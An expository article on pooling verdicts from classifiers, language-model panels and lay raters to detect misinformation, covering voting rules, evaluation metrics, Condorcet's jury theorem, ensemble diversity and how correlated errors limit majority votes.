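# Combining votes to detect misinformation: classifier ensembles, crowds and correlated errors

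## What is judged, who votes and how votes are counted

Misinformation detection means deciding whether content such as a political claim, a news article or a social-media post is false or misleading. Professional fact-checkers do this by hand and cannot keep up with the volume of material online. Researchers and platforms have therefore turned to programs trained on past examples, language models that read evidence, and ordinary people who rate what they see. These alternatives are cheaper, but all of them make many mistakes. A common remedy is to combine several verdicts on the same item, in the hope that the correct ones will outweigh the wrong ones.

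How well combining votes works depends on whether the judges make their mistakes independently or together. Five matching verdicts carry far more information if they are based on separate readings of the evidence than if they repeat one misreading, but the count is five to zero either way. Anyone who relies on a pooled verdict therefore needs some idea of how independent the agreeing votes are.

A *voter* (or *member*) is any source whose verdict a system combines with others. An *ensemble* is a set of classifiers or models whose outputs a system combines, and a *panel* is an ensemble of language models.

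### The task and its labels

The input is usually one or two sentences and the output is a label from a short list. Annotators for *FEVER* (2018), a large early dataset, used only Wikipedia to mark each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) moved the task to the open web, with 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. It also added a fourth verdict, conflicting evidence, for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

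The boundaries between these labels are imprecise. *OpenFC* (2026), a fact-checking system that searches the web, defines a claim as refuted if it is materially false in one key respect, even when the rest is accurate. It uses "not enough information" both for claims too vague to check and for claims on which the search found nothing reliable.

Some benchmarks, such as the one in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), test only whether a given document supports a given statement. A false statement counts as supported if the document contains the same falsehood, so a good score is only indirect evidence of an ability to spot misinformation.

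Every dataset has its own scale, so comparing datasets requires merging some labels. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) collected 75 datasets in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* and reduced the labels of those they analysed to true, false, mixed and unknown, counting "mostly true" as true. Voting is simplest with two labels, because an odd number of voters then always produces a majority. With four labels, five voters can split two, two and one.

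### Where reference verdicts come from

Researchers score votes against a *reference verdict*, a label they treat as correct. It normally comes from professional fact-checkers or from annotators hired to label a dataset.

A professional fact-checking verdict is often the result of a vote too. At PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, a reporter researches the statement and proposes a rating, which stands if at least two of three editors agree (Gillin, 2016, *Readers query PolitiFact editors at Florida forum*). *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) describes a different practice elsewhere, in which several professionals revise their assessments until they reach a consensus.

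Annotators who judge claims sometimes disagree, and so do trained professionals. For AVeriTeC, one annotator extracted the claim from a fact-checking article. A second wrote questions, answered them from the web and gave a provisional verdict, and a third gave a verdict from those questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and the claim was discarded if the verdicts still differed. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had 100 claims annotated again, agreement on the verdict was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter correction for chance gave 0.503.

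Some reference verdicts are wrong. Seo and colleagues used four language models to look for suspicious labels among 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. They inspected 344 items by hand and found that 117 of the 1,749 (6.7%) had the wrong label and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. After the corrections, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth in the ranking. These figures are probably too low, because the search would have missed any mistake that all four models shared with the original annotator.

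Many claims also lack the context needed to check them. Thibault and colleagues give the example of a claim that "the senator" said the earth is flat, which nobody can check without knowing which senator. Their annotators judged that at least half of the claims in 29 datasets were impossible to assess without searching for evidence. In the same study, two human experts reviewed 100 answers from GPT-4 with web search that had been marked wrong on the LIAR-New dataset, and agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 of them. Sometimes the model had assessed only the sentence, while the fact-checker had assessed the doctored video that came with it.

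Fact-checkers choose claims that look false, so 62% of the claims in AVeriTeC's test set are labelled "refuted". A program that always answered "refuted" would score 62% on this set but be useless on a platform where most posts are true.

### Three kinds of voter

The first kind of voter is a trained text classifier. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tests a very simple one. It gives each word in a claim a weight, which is high if the word is frequent in the claim and rare elsewhere, and a logistic regression converts those weights into a probability for each label. The classifier gets no evidence. On ClimateCheck, a set of social-media claims about climate, each with one of three labels, it was right 60.2% of the time, against 34.9% for random guessing. DistilRoBERTa, a small neural network pretrained on general text and then trained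 on the same claims, reached 61.7%.

Both programs have learned which words tend to accompany which label, and those associations may have little to do with truth. In TruthSeeker2023, another dataset, Thibault and colleagues found that nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled "false". Two classifiers trained on those tweets would probably both learn that pattern and mislabel the same accurate tweets about politicians as false.

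A language model can work from evidence instead. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a model with nine billion parameters a claim, its speaker and date, and usually eight passages, some relevant and some written for other claims. The model returned one of AVeriTeC's four verdicts and was right on 186 of 300 claims (62%). Always choosing the most common verdict in this sample would have been right on 35%. In earlier tests on two sets of 100 claims, where the passages came from an automatic search, the model was right on 50 and 39. Always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66 and 60.

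The third kind of voter is a lay person. Participants in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* saw headlines formatted as Facebook posts, with a picture and an opening sentence, and answered yes or no when asked whether the claim was accurate to the best of their knowledge. The study used 15 true and 15 false headlines, though the researchers realised afterwards that one "false" headline, about bats as the source of the virus, was closer to misleading or unverified. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, participants answered the same question on a scale from 1 to 6, so their votes have a strength as well as a direction.

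If anyone may flag a post, a group can coordinate to bury accurate content it dislikes. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* argues that inviting randomly chosen people to rate a given item largely removes this danger, because a large number of attackers would have to be invited.

### Hard, soft and weighted voting

Suppose that *K* voters each give a probability $p_k$ that a claim is false.

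*Hard voting* turns each probability into a yes-or-no vote, usually at a threshold of one half, and decides by ordinary majority. The ensemble's output is "false" if more than half of the votes are "false".

*Soft voting* averages the probabilities first and applies the threshold once, at the end:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

*Weighted voting* gives some voters more say than others, often because they were more accurate on earlier data. It works with either rule. The weighted soft vote is $\sum w_k p_k / \sum w_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight of voter *k*.

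The rules can give different results for the same claim. If three classifiers put the probability that a claim is false at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, hard voting with a threshold of 0.5 labels it false by two votes to one. Soft voting labels it true because the average is 0.40. Only soft voting takes into account that the first two classifiers were barely past the threshold and the third was much more confident. A weighted hard vote that counts the third classifier three times also labels the claim true, by three votes to two.

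Soft voting is the better rule here only if the third classifier's past accuracy supports its score of 0.10. Many classifiers produce extreme probabilities that their past accuracy does not support, and one such classifier can move the average across the threshold. Scores from different classifiers may also be on different scales. *DWT-Fusion* (2026), a method for recognising machine-written text, therefore normalises each score against a separate calibration set before the soft vote and uses the same set to choose the final threshold.

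Averaging lay ratings on a six-point scale is a form of soft voting. Ratings of 3, 3 and 6 have a mean of 4, on the "accurate" side of the midpoint, although two of the three raters leaned towards "inaccurate".

Studies use different rules for ties. *FIBER* (2026), another study of machine-written text, has 14 detectors vote and requires strictly more than half for a positive verdict, so a seven-to-seven tie means "written by a human". The hard vote in *DWT-Fusion* returns the positive verdict at exactly one half, so the same split would produce the opposite answer. Pavlíček and colleagues, who gave the same model each claim five times with the passages in a different order, counted a tie as "not enough information".

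With more than two possible answers, a majority (more than half of the votes) also differs from a plurality (more votes than any other answer).

### How to score voters and votes

In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false. It flags 80 of the false posts and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 true ones. A "positive" is a flagged post, so a true positive is a false post that the detector flagged.

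| Measure | Definition | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that match the reference verdict | (80 + 810) / 1,000 = 89% |
| True-positive rate | share of false posts that the detector flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of true posts that the detector flags | 90 / 900 = 10% |
| Precision | share of flagged posts that are false | 80 / 170 = 47% |

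A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 90%, one point higher than this detector's. Precision also depends on the share of posts that are false. If half of the 1,000 posts were false and the two rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 47% to 89%. A benchmark made of posts picked by fact-checkers can therefore make a detector's flags look much more trustworthy than they would be on a live platform.

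Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate (0.59 in the case above), or macro-F1, which averages the F1 of every label and so gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. Macro-F1 can differ greatly from accuracy. The best system that Usmanova and colleagues tested on AVeriTeC had an accuracy of 70.9% and a macro-F1 of 48.2%.

The AUC, or area under the curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher falsehood score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. If two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4 and two true claims score 0.6 and 0.2, the false claim has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

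*Error correlation* describes a pair of voters, while the measures above each describe a single voter or pooled verdict. It is the correlation between the two voters' scores on the same items, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. For example, two voters might each be right on 80 of 100 claims. If they err independently, they should both be wrong on about 4 claims (0.2 × 0.2 × 100), and the correlation is zero. If they are both wrong on 12, it is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. If they are wrong on the same 20 claims, it is 1.

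Raw agreement is a poor measure of how correlated voters' errors are. The two independent voters would still agree on 68 of the 100 claims because both are usually right. With more than two labels, voters who are wrong about the same claim may also choose different wrong answers, which harms a vote less than a shared wrong answer. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that with four verdicts, two wrong answers picked at random would match one time in three.

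Wrong reference verdicts make voters' errors look more correlated than they are. When a label is wrong, every voter who judged the claim correctly is marked wrong on the same item, so some of the error correlation in any benchmark must come from bad labels. Usmanova and colleagues treat accuracy differences below about five points as within annotation noise.

### Better than the average member, or better than the best?

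A report that voting "improves accuracy" is incomplete unless it names the baseline. The baseline may be the *average member*, meaning the expected accuracy of a voter picked at random, or the *best member*, meaning the accuracy of the strongest voter alone.

A vote often beats the ensemble's average member but loses to its best one. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), ensembles of five language models answered general benchmark questions. The average member was right on 65.5% of questions, the majority vote on 72.4%, the plurality vote on 78.1% and the best member on 84.7%. The 5.7-point gap between the two votes comes entirely from the counting rule, because the majority vote is scored as not correct whenever no answer gets more than half the votes.

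Voting also failed to beat the best single member on other subjects. On the medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models reached 88.0% and the best single model 88.3%. The difference was well within chance, but the vote cost about ten times as much to run. On questions of Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models reached 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. For misinformation itself, Pavlíček and colleagues mention a small early trial on 300 FEVER claims, in which a majority vote of four detectors did not beat the best one.

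The comparison with the best member is fair only if somebody could have identified that member beforehand. The five-model study therefore chose the best member on one half of the questions and scored it on the other. Choosing a committee in hindsight can also inflate the vote's score. *From Small to Large* reported 89.4% for its best four-model committee, but found that committee by searching every possible one for the highest score.

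Whether to compare a vote with its best member or its average member depends on what the user knows. An engineer with a few hundred labelled claims can measure each classifier and keep the best, so a vote that only beats the average is of little use to them. A platform that collects a handful of ratings from each of many strangers can hardly tell who its best rater is, so the average member is the more realistic comparison. When the voters are repeated readings by one model, as in the vote of five, they should all be about equally accurate, and the two comparisons give nearly the same result. In that case, the vote was right on 196 of the 300 claims, against 186 for a single reading. The five readings were unanimous on 200 claims.

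## Theory: what voting achieves when errors are independent

Combining five readings by one model in a vote classified only ten more of the 300 claims correctly than a single reading did. Five voters with the same 62% accuracy but independent errors would have classified about 29 more correctly. The larger figure follows from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

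### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem is about a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number *n* of voters each pick an answer and the majority decides. Condorcet made two assumptions about the voters:

- Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and *p* is above one half.
- The voters err independently, so learning that one of them is wrong does not change the odds that another is.

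Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* also assumes that the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. This assumption makes no difference if voters are equally accurate whichever answer is correct, but few misinformation detectors meet that condition.

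The probability of a correct majority is a binomial sum:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. With three voters and *p* = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The sum is 0.784.

| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters | 21 voters |
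|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.974 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.826 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.174 |

To see why the numbers rise, suppose two more voters join a group of 2*m* − 1. They can change the outcome only if the existing vote is decided by a margin of one. Either the group was right by one vote and both newcomers are wrong, or it was wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right. Subtracting the probability of the harmful change from that of the helpful one gives

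$$P_{2m+1} - P_{2m-1} = \binom{2m-1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m\,(2p-1)$$

The sign depends only on the last factor, which is positive if *p* is above one half. For *p* = 0.7, going from one voter to three raises the majority's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and going from three to five raises it by another 5.3. The gains shrink because close votes become rarer.

The limit has a simpler explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares to tossing a biased coin. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes gets close to *p* as the group grows. If *p* is 0.7, about 70% of a very large group will vote for the right answer, which is more than the half needed for a majority.

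Both arguments reverse when each voter is right less than half the time. Voters who are each right 40% of the time form a correct majority 35% of the time in a group of three and only 17% of the time in a group of 21. Accuracy can fall below one half on false claims that most readers find convincing. Polling more of the same readers about such a claim makes a wrong verdict more likely.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a vote will beat its best member, because it assumes that all members are equally accurate. If three independent voters have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is better than the average member (70%) but much worse than the best. Giving the strongest voter more weight can avoid this loss.

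### Independent errors, not independent verdicts

Voters whose errors are independent still normally agree more often than chance, because they all respond to the truth. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (2025) therefore assumes independence only given the true label. Among false claims, knowing whether one detector flagged a claim must not help predict whether another did, and the same must hold among true claims.

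Vardeman and Morris (2013) argue in *Majority Voting by Independent Classifiers Can Increase Error Rates* that Condorcet's theorem supports voting only if the classification *errors* are independent. Independent classifiers are not enough, and neither are merely uncorrelated errors. According to the paper, people who cite the theorem often miss this distinction.

Majority voting can be less accurate than a single classifier even when the classifiers' verdicts are independent. In a constructed case, three detectors judge a set of claims, half of them false, and produce each of the eight possible combinations of verdicts equally often, which makes their verdicts independent. When the detectors are unanimous, they are always right, but when they split, the majority is right only 40% of the time. Each detector is therefore right on 60% of the claims, and the majority on 55%.

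Zero correlation between detectors' errors also does not guarantee the accuracy that full independence would give. Suppose three detectors judge 100 claims. All three are right on 28, exactly one is wrong on 24, and exactly two are wrong on 48, with the errors spread evenly among them. Each detector is right on 60 claims. Any two are both wrong on 16, as independence predicts (0.4 × 0.4 × 100), so the error correlation of every pair is zero. Yet the majority is right on only 52 claims, whereas three fully independent detectors would produce a correct majority on about 65. Near-zero pairwise correlations are therefore encouraging but not conclusive, because they do not measure how errors combine in groups of three or more.

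### Accuracy must exceed one half in each class

If votes are independent only given the truth, the accuracy condition must also hold given the truth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's courtroom example, each judge must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. A judge can be right more often than not overall and still fail this condition in one of the two cases.

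Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, worked out what happens then. Suppose that a set of cautious detectors each flag 40% of false claims and 5% of true ones. On a balanced set of claims each has an accuracy of (40 + 95) / 2 = 67.5%, which looks comfortably above one half. But on a typical false claim most of the detectors stay silent, and the larger the group, the more certain it is that the silent ones will be the majority. Applying the binomial formula to each class separately gives these results:

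| Detectors voting | False claims that the majority flags | True claims that the majority flags | Accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 0.7% | 67.2% |
| 9 | 26.7% | under 0.01% | 63.3% |
| 21 | 17.4% | practically 0 | 58.7% |
| 101 | about 2% | practically 0 | about 51% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Zhu shows that, in general, a large majority vote on balanced classes improves on the average member only if the average true-positive rate is at least 50% and the average false-positive rate is at most 50%. The result also requires limited total correlation among members and excludes groups whose average member is worse than chance. The vote ends up flagging nothing if both average rates are below 50%, and everything if both are above.

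Zhu disputed a common interpretation of research on "weak learners", which are classifiers only slightly better than guessing. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that an algorithm can turn weak learners into an arbitrarily accurate classifier. But his algorithm builds the classifiers in sequence, and his proof does not cover a simple majority vote among them.

When only 10% of posts are false, accuracy alone would not show the failure, because a majority vote that flags nothing is 90% accurate, while one of these detectors alone is 89.5% accurate.

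Combining a few cautious detectors by vote can make their flags more reliable. On balanced data, 89% of a single detector's flags are correct, compared with 98% for a vote of three, but the vote misses more false claims. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Baker, Xu and colleagues (2014) therefore compared three-member votes with single classifiers across all thresholds in *Comment by Baker, Xu, Hu, and Huang and Reply*, a response to Vardeman and Morris. They found that voting generally worked well when errors were independent given the class, but that such independence does not guarantee an improvement.

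*Majority Voting Versus Learned-Threshold Score Aggregation for Verifying IoT Security Events* (2026) reports a similar loss for network security alerts. Seven detectors voted on 56,000 events, and only three of the seven raised an alert on more than 60% of them, one short of a majority. The vote caught 30.9% of attacks, against 48.3% for the local detector alone, while precision hardly changed (76.1% against 77.5%). Because the study had only seven devices, the confidence intervals for the loss are wide and include zero, but the direction matches what Zhu's analysis predicts.

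Majority voting fails in the 40%-and-5% case because its threshold is one half. A large group would cast about 40% of its votes for "false" when a claim is false and about 5% when it is true, so the vote share separates the two kinds of claim almost perfectly. Both shares are below one half, however, so a simple majority would treat them the same.

Even class-by-class accuracy is an average over many claims, so a detector that is right on 70% of false claims may still be wrong nearly every time about one kind of false claim. *StackingNet* (2026), a method for combining AI models, uses a stricter version of the theorem, which assumes that every classifier is more likely to be right than wrong on *each* item.

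### Averages: error minus diversity

A second piece of mathematics applies to averages of numerical estimates and does not require independence at all. Let the estimates be $x_1, \dots, x_n$, their mean $\bar{x}$ and the true value $\theta$. Each voter's error splits into two parts:

$$x_i - \theta = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - \theta)$$

Square both sides and average over the voters. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and what remains can be rearranged as

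$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of an ensemble's average prediction equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) derived this for neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* and called the variance term the ensemble's ambiguity. Writers on the wisdom of crowds know the same equation from Scott Page of the University of Michigan, who calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem.

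Suppose three detectors put the probability that a claim is false at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the claim is false, so the true value is 1. The mean estimate is 0.6, and its squared error is 0.16. The individual squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The variance of the three estimates is 0.06, and subtracting it from the average squared error gives the squared error of the mean, 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16.

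Because a variance is never negative, the squared error of the average estimate is never larger than the members' average squared error. It can easily be larger than the best member's squared error, which was 0.01 here.

Calculating the variance takes no labels, so Krogh and Vedelsby could estimate it from unlabelled examples. This is attractive for fact-checking because labels are expensive. The members' average squared error is always at least as large as their variance, so strong disagreement proves that some of them are far off, but agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. If three detectors all answer 0.3 when the correct answer is 1, their variance is zero and their squared error is 0.49.

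Changing the variance requires changing the estimates, which usually changes the average error too. More diversity is therefore not always better, although many people have concluded that it is from the minus sign in front of the variance. If the third detector in the example answers 0 instead of 0.3, the variance rises from 0.06 to 0.14, but the average error rises more, from 0.22 to 0.39, so the error of the mean rises from 0.16 to 0.25. If the third detector answers 0.9, the variance falls to 0.02 and the error of the mean falls to 0.04.

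*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of political arguments for diversity, calls the roles of ability and diversity in the equation asymmetric. If the average individual error falls to zero, the group's error must also be zero, but raising diversity, however far, does not guarantee that the group's error will fall.

Krogh and Vedelsby note that more disagreement helps as long as individual errors do not increase. Their experiment shows how hard that is to arrange. They trained five networks on 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each, in the hope that the extra disagreement would outweigh the poorer training. The combined error was the same as with nothing withheld. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes raised the error and sometimes lowered it.

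In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), Wood, Mu and colleagues extended the identity to a wide family of error measures, each with its own way of averaging. Here too, greater diversity reduces the expected error only if the members' own errors stay fixed. When they compared ensembles of small and larger neural networks at recognising handwritten digits, the small networks were considerably more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower error because its members were much more accurate individually.

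Giving up some individual accuracy for diversity can also make the majority more accurate. *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) reports a simulation in which agents each predicted a good or bad outcome from a few attributes and then voted. Some agents earned a fixed reward for being right, and others earned more when few others were right. The second scheme, combined with a rule against copying, produced the most accurate majorities and the least accurate individuals. However, we cannot tell from the identity alone when such a trade will improve the vote.

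### Majorities: disagreement that helps and disagreement that hurts

The identity does not carry over to majority votes, which are simply right or wrong. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, found the nearest equivalent for two-label problems:

$$\text{majority error} = \text{average error} - \text{good diversity} + \text{bad diversity}$$

Good diversity is the share of all votes that dissent from a correct majority, and bad diversity is the share that dissent from a wrong one. Good diversity lowers the majority's error and bad diversity raises it, as two five-voter splits show. If the vote is 3–2 for the right answer, the average member's error is 0.4 but the majority's is 0, so the two dissenters account for a gain of 0.4. If it is 3–2 for the wrong answer, the average error is 0.6 but the majority's is 1, because the two dissenters were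 right and were outvoted.

Three voters who are each right 60% of the time can therefore produce very different majorities:

| How the errors fall | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two right on 90% of claims, none on the rest | 0.30 | 0 | 90% |
| Independent errors | 0.144 | 0.096 | 64.8% |
| All three always right or wrong together | 0 | 0 | 60% |
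| All right on 40% of claims, exactly one on the rest | 0 | 0.20 | 40% |

The last group disagrees far more than the three identical voters and does much worse. In the worst case, a three-member vote has one and a half times the average member's error, and for larger groups the factor approaches two. Adding members does not reliably reduce the error either. Bax (2021) showed in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* that any odd number of voters drawn from an ensemble may be the best number, depending on how the errors are distributed.

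Wood and colleagues proved that when verdicts count only as right or wrong, the gain from combining them cannot be calculated from any measure of disagreement that ignores the true labels. This holds for every combining rule, including majority voting. Someone with many verdicts but few labels therefore cannot tell whether the vote of five detectors beats the average detector just by counting how often they disagree on unlabelled posts.

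Researchers have nevertheless looked for a diversity score that predicts voting accuracy. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested a range of scores and doubted that they help in building real ensembles. *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* (2020) disputes the earlier finding of no clear link between diversity and accuracy, based on extensive experiments.

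The findings may conflict partly because the experiments vary different things. When Wood and colleagues changed only the number of decision trees in an ensemble, the squared correlation between diversity and the ensemble's gain over its average tree was above 0.99. When they kept ten trees and changed their depth, which also changes how good each tree is, it fell to about 0.59. Someone choosing among different language models or classifiers is in the second situation.

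The effect of voting on accuracy is also less predictable in small ensembles than in large ones. Brown and Kuncheva drew ensembles of between 1 and 1,001 members from a pool of 2,000 simple classifiers, with 50 draws for each size. When the classifiers in the pool were only slightly better than chance, some ensembles of three did far better than their average member and others far worse, while those of 1,001 all gained by similar amounts. With only three or five models, the members' average accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing the vote itself on labelled claims.

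## Theory: what shared errors do to a majority

Most sets of claims contain easy ones and hard ones, and different voters tend to find the same ones hard. Suppose all voters are equally good and err independently on any given claim, but their accuracy depends on the claim. In the 80/30 mix, each voter is right with probability 0.8 on 80% of the claims and 0.3 on the rest. In the 95/45 mix, each voter is right with probability 0.95 on half of the claims and 0.45 on the other half. Average accuracy is 0.70 in both mixes, so a test of single voters could not tell them apart. Majorities do very differently on the two:

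| Claims | 1 voter | 3 voters | 9 voters | 21 voters | 101 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/30 mix | 70% | 76.0% | 80.4% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 95/45 mix | 70% | 70.9% | 68.9% | 66.0% | 57.8% | 50% |

Condorcet's theorem, and its reversal for accuracies below one half, still apply to each claim separately. A large vote is therefore right on the claims where voters are more likely to be right than wrong, and its overall accuracy is the share of such claims, whatever the voters' average accuracy. A very large group gets the hard claims wrong whether its voters' accuracy on them is 0.45 or 0.05.

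In the 95/45 mix, three voters do slightly better than one, but nine do worse than one, so a trial with only three could also mislead someone into adding more.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves a general result for voters who err independently once their shared circumstances are held fixed. As the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that those circumstances lower each voter's accuracy below one half. If they never do, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100%, but correlation slows the improvement.

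### The effective number of votes

In both mixes the voters' errors are correlated, because a claim that one voter gets wrong is more likely to be a hard one. In the 95/45 mix, a voter is wrong on 30% of all claims but on 51% of the claims that another voter gets wrong.

Let *r* be the error correlation between any two voters, *p* the accuracy of each and *n* their number. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score has variance $p(1-p)$, and two voters' scores have covariance $r\,p(1-p)$. The share of right votes, $\bar{X}$, is the average of *n* scores, so its variance adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides by *n*²:

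$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\,r\bigr]$$

With *m* independent voters the variance would be $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Voters | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
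| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from five voters to a thousand adds the equivalent of one independent vote. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, measured a correlation of 0.96 among three language models that picked stocks, which made their three votes worth 1.03 independent votes.

If all voters are equally accurate but some pairs are more correlated than others, the formula holds with the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose 1,000 voters form 100 blocs of ten, where members of a bloc always vote alike and the blocs err independently. The average correlation is only 0.009, and the formula gives 100 effective votes. With five blocs of 200, it gives five. A larger population therefore adds effective votes only if it contains more separate blocs. More generally, Pivato (2017) proves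 in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that a suitable voting rule converges on the right answer, despite significant correlation, if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows.

The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, and it can be a very poor guide to accuracy. In the 95/45 mix, *r* is 0.30 and the ceiling is 3.4 effective votes. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority 78% of the time, but the majority vote of a very large group on this mix is right only half the time.

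### The error floor

The two mixes have only two levels of difficulty. A common model in research on language-model panels lets difficulty vary continuously. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give each voter *i* an unobserved score for each claim, which one can think of as how hard that voter finds it:

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i$$

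*W* is the difficulty that all voters share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part specific to voter *i*. These terms are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A voter is right if their score is at most $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This cutoff makes each voter right with probability *p* overall. The *latent correlation* *ρ* is the correlation between two voters' scores.

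For a claim with shared difficulty *w*, each voter is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,w}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when $\sqrt{\rho}\,w$ is below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. A very large majority is therefore wrong whenever *W* exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{\rho}$, which happens with probability

$$\text{error floor} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

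For *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.5, $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ is 0.842, and dividing by 0.707 gives 1.19, so the floor is 11.7%. A majority of three such voters errs about 16% of the time. A majority of three *independent* voters with the same accuracy would err 10.4% of the time, which is less often than a majority of infinitely many correlated voters.

| Accuracy of each voter | Error of one voter | Floor, *ρ* = 0.2 | Floor, *ρ* = 0.5 | Floor, *ρ* = 0.8 |
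|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 3.0% | 11.7% | 17.3% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 12.0% | 22.9% | 27.9% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 28.6% | 36.0% | 38.8% |

At the same correlation, majority voting removes a larger share of the error when the individual voters are more accurate. With *ρ* = 0.5 and an unlimited number of voters, it removes about two thirds of the error if each voter has an accuracy of 0.9, but only a tenth if each has an accuracy of 0.6.

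Li and Hai allow accuracy and correlation to differ between good and bad cases. A misinformation detector would then have one minimum error rate for the false claims it misses and another for the true claims it wrongly flags. If its members each catch 70% of false claims, with a latent correlation of 0.5, a majority vote among very many of them would still miss 23% of those claims. If they each pass 90% of true claims, with a latent correlation of 0.2, the vote would hardly ever flag a true one.

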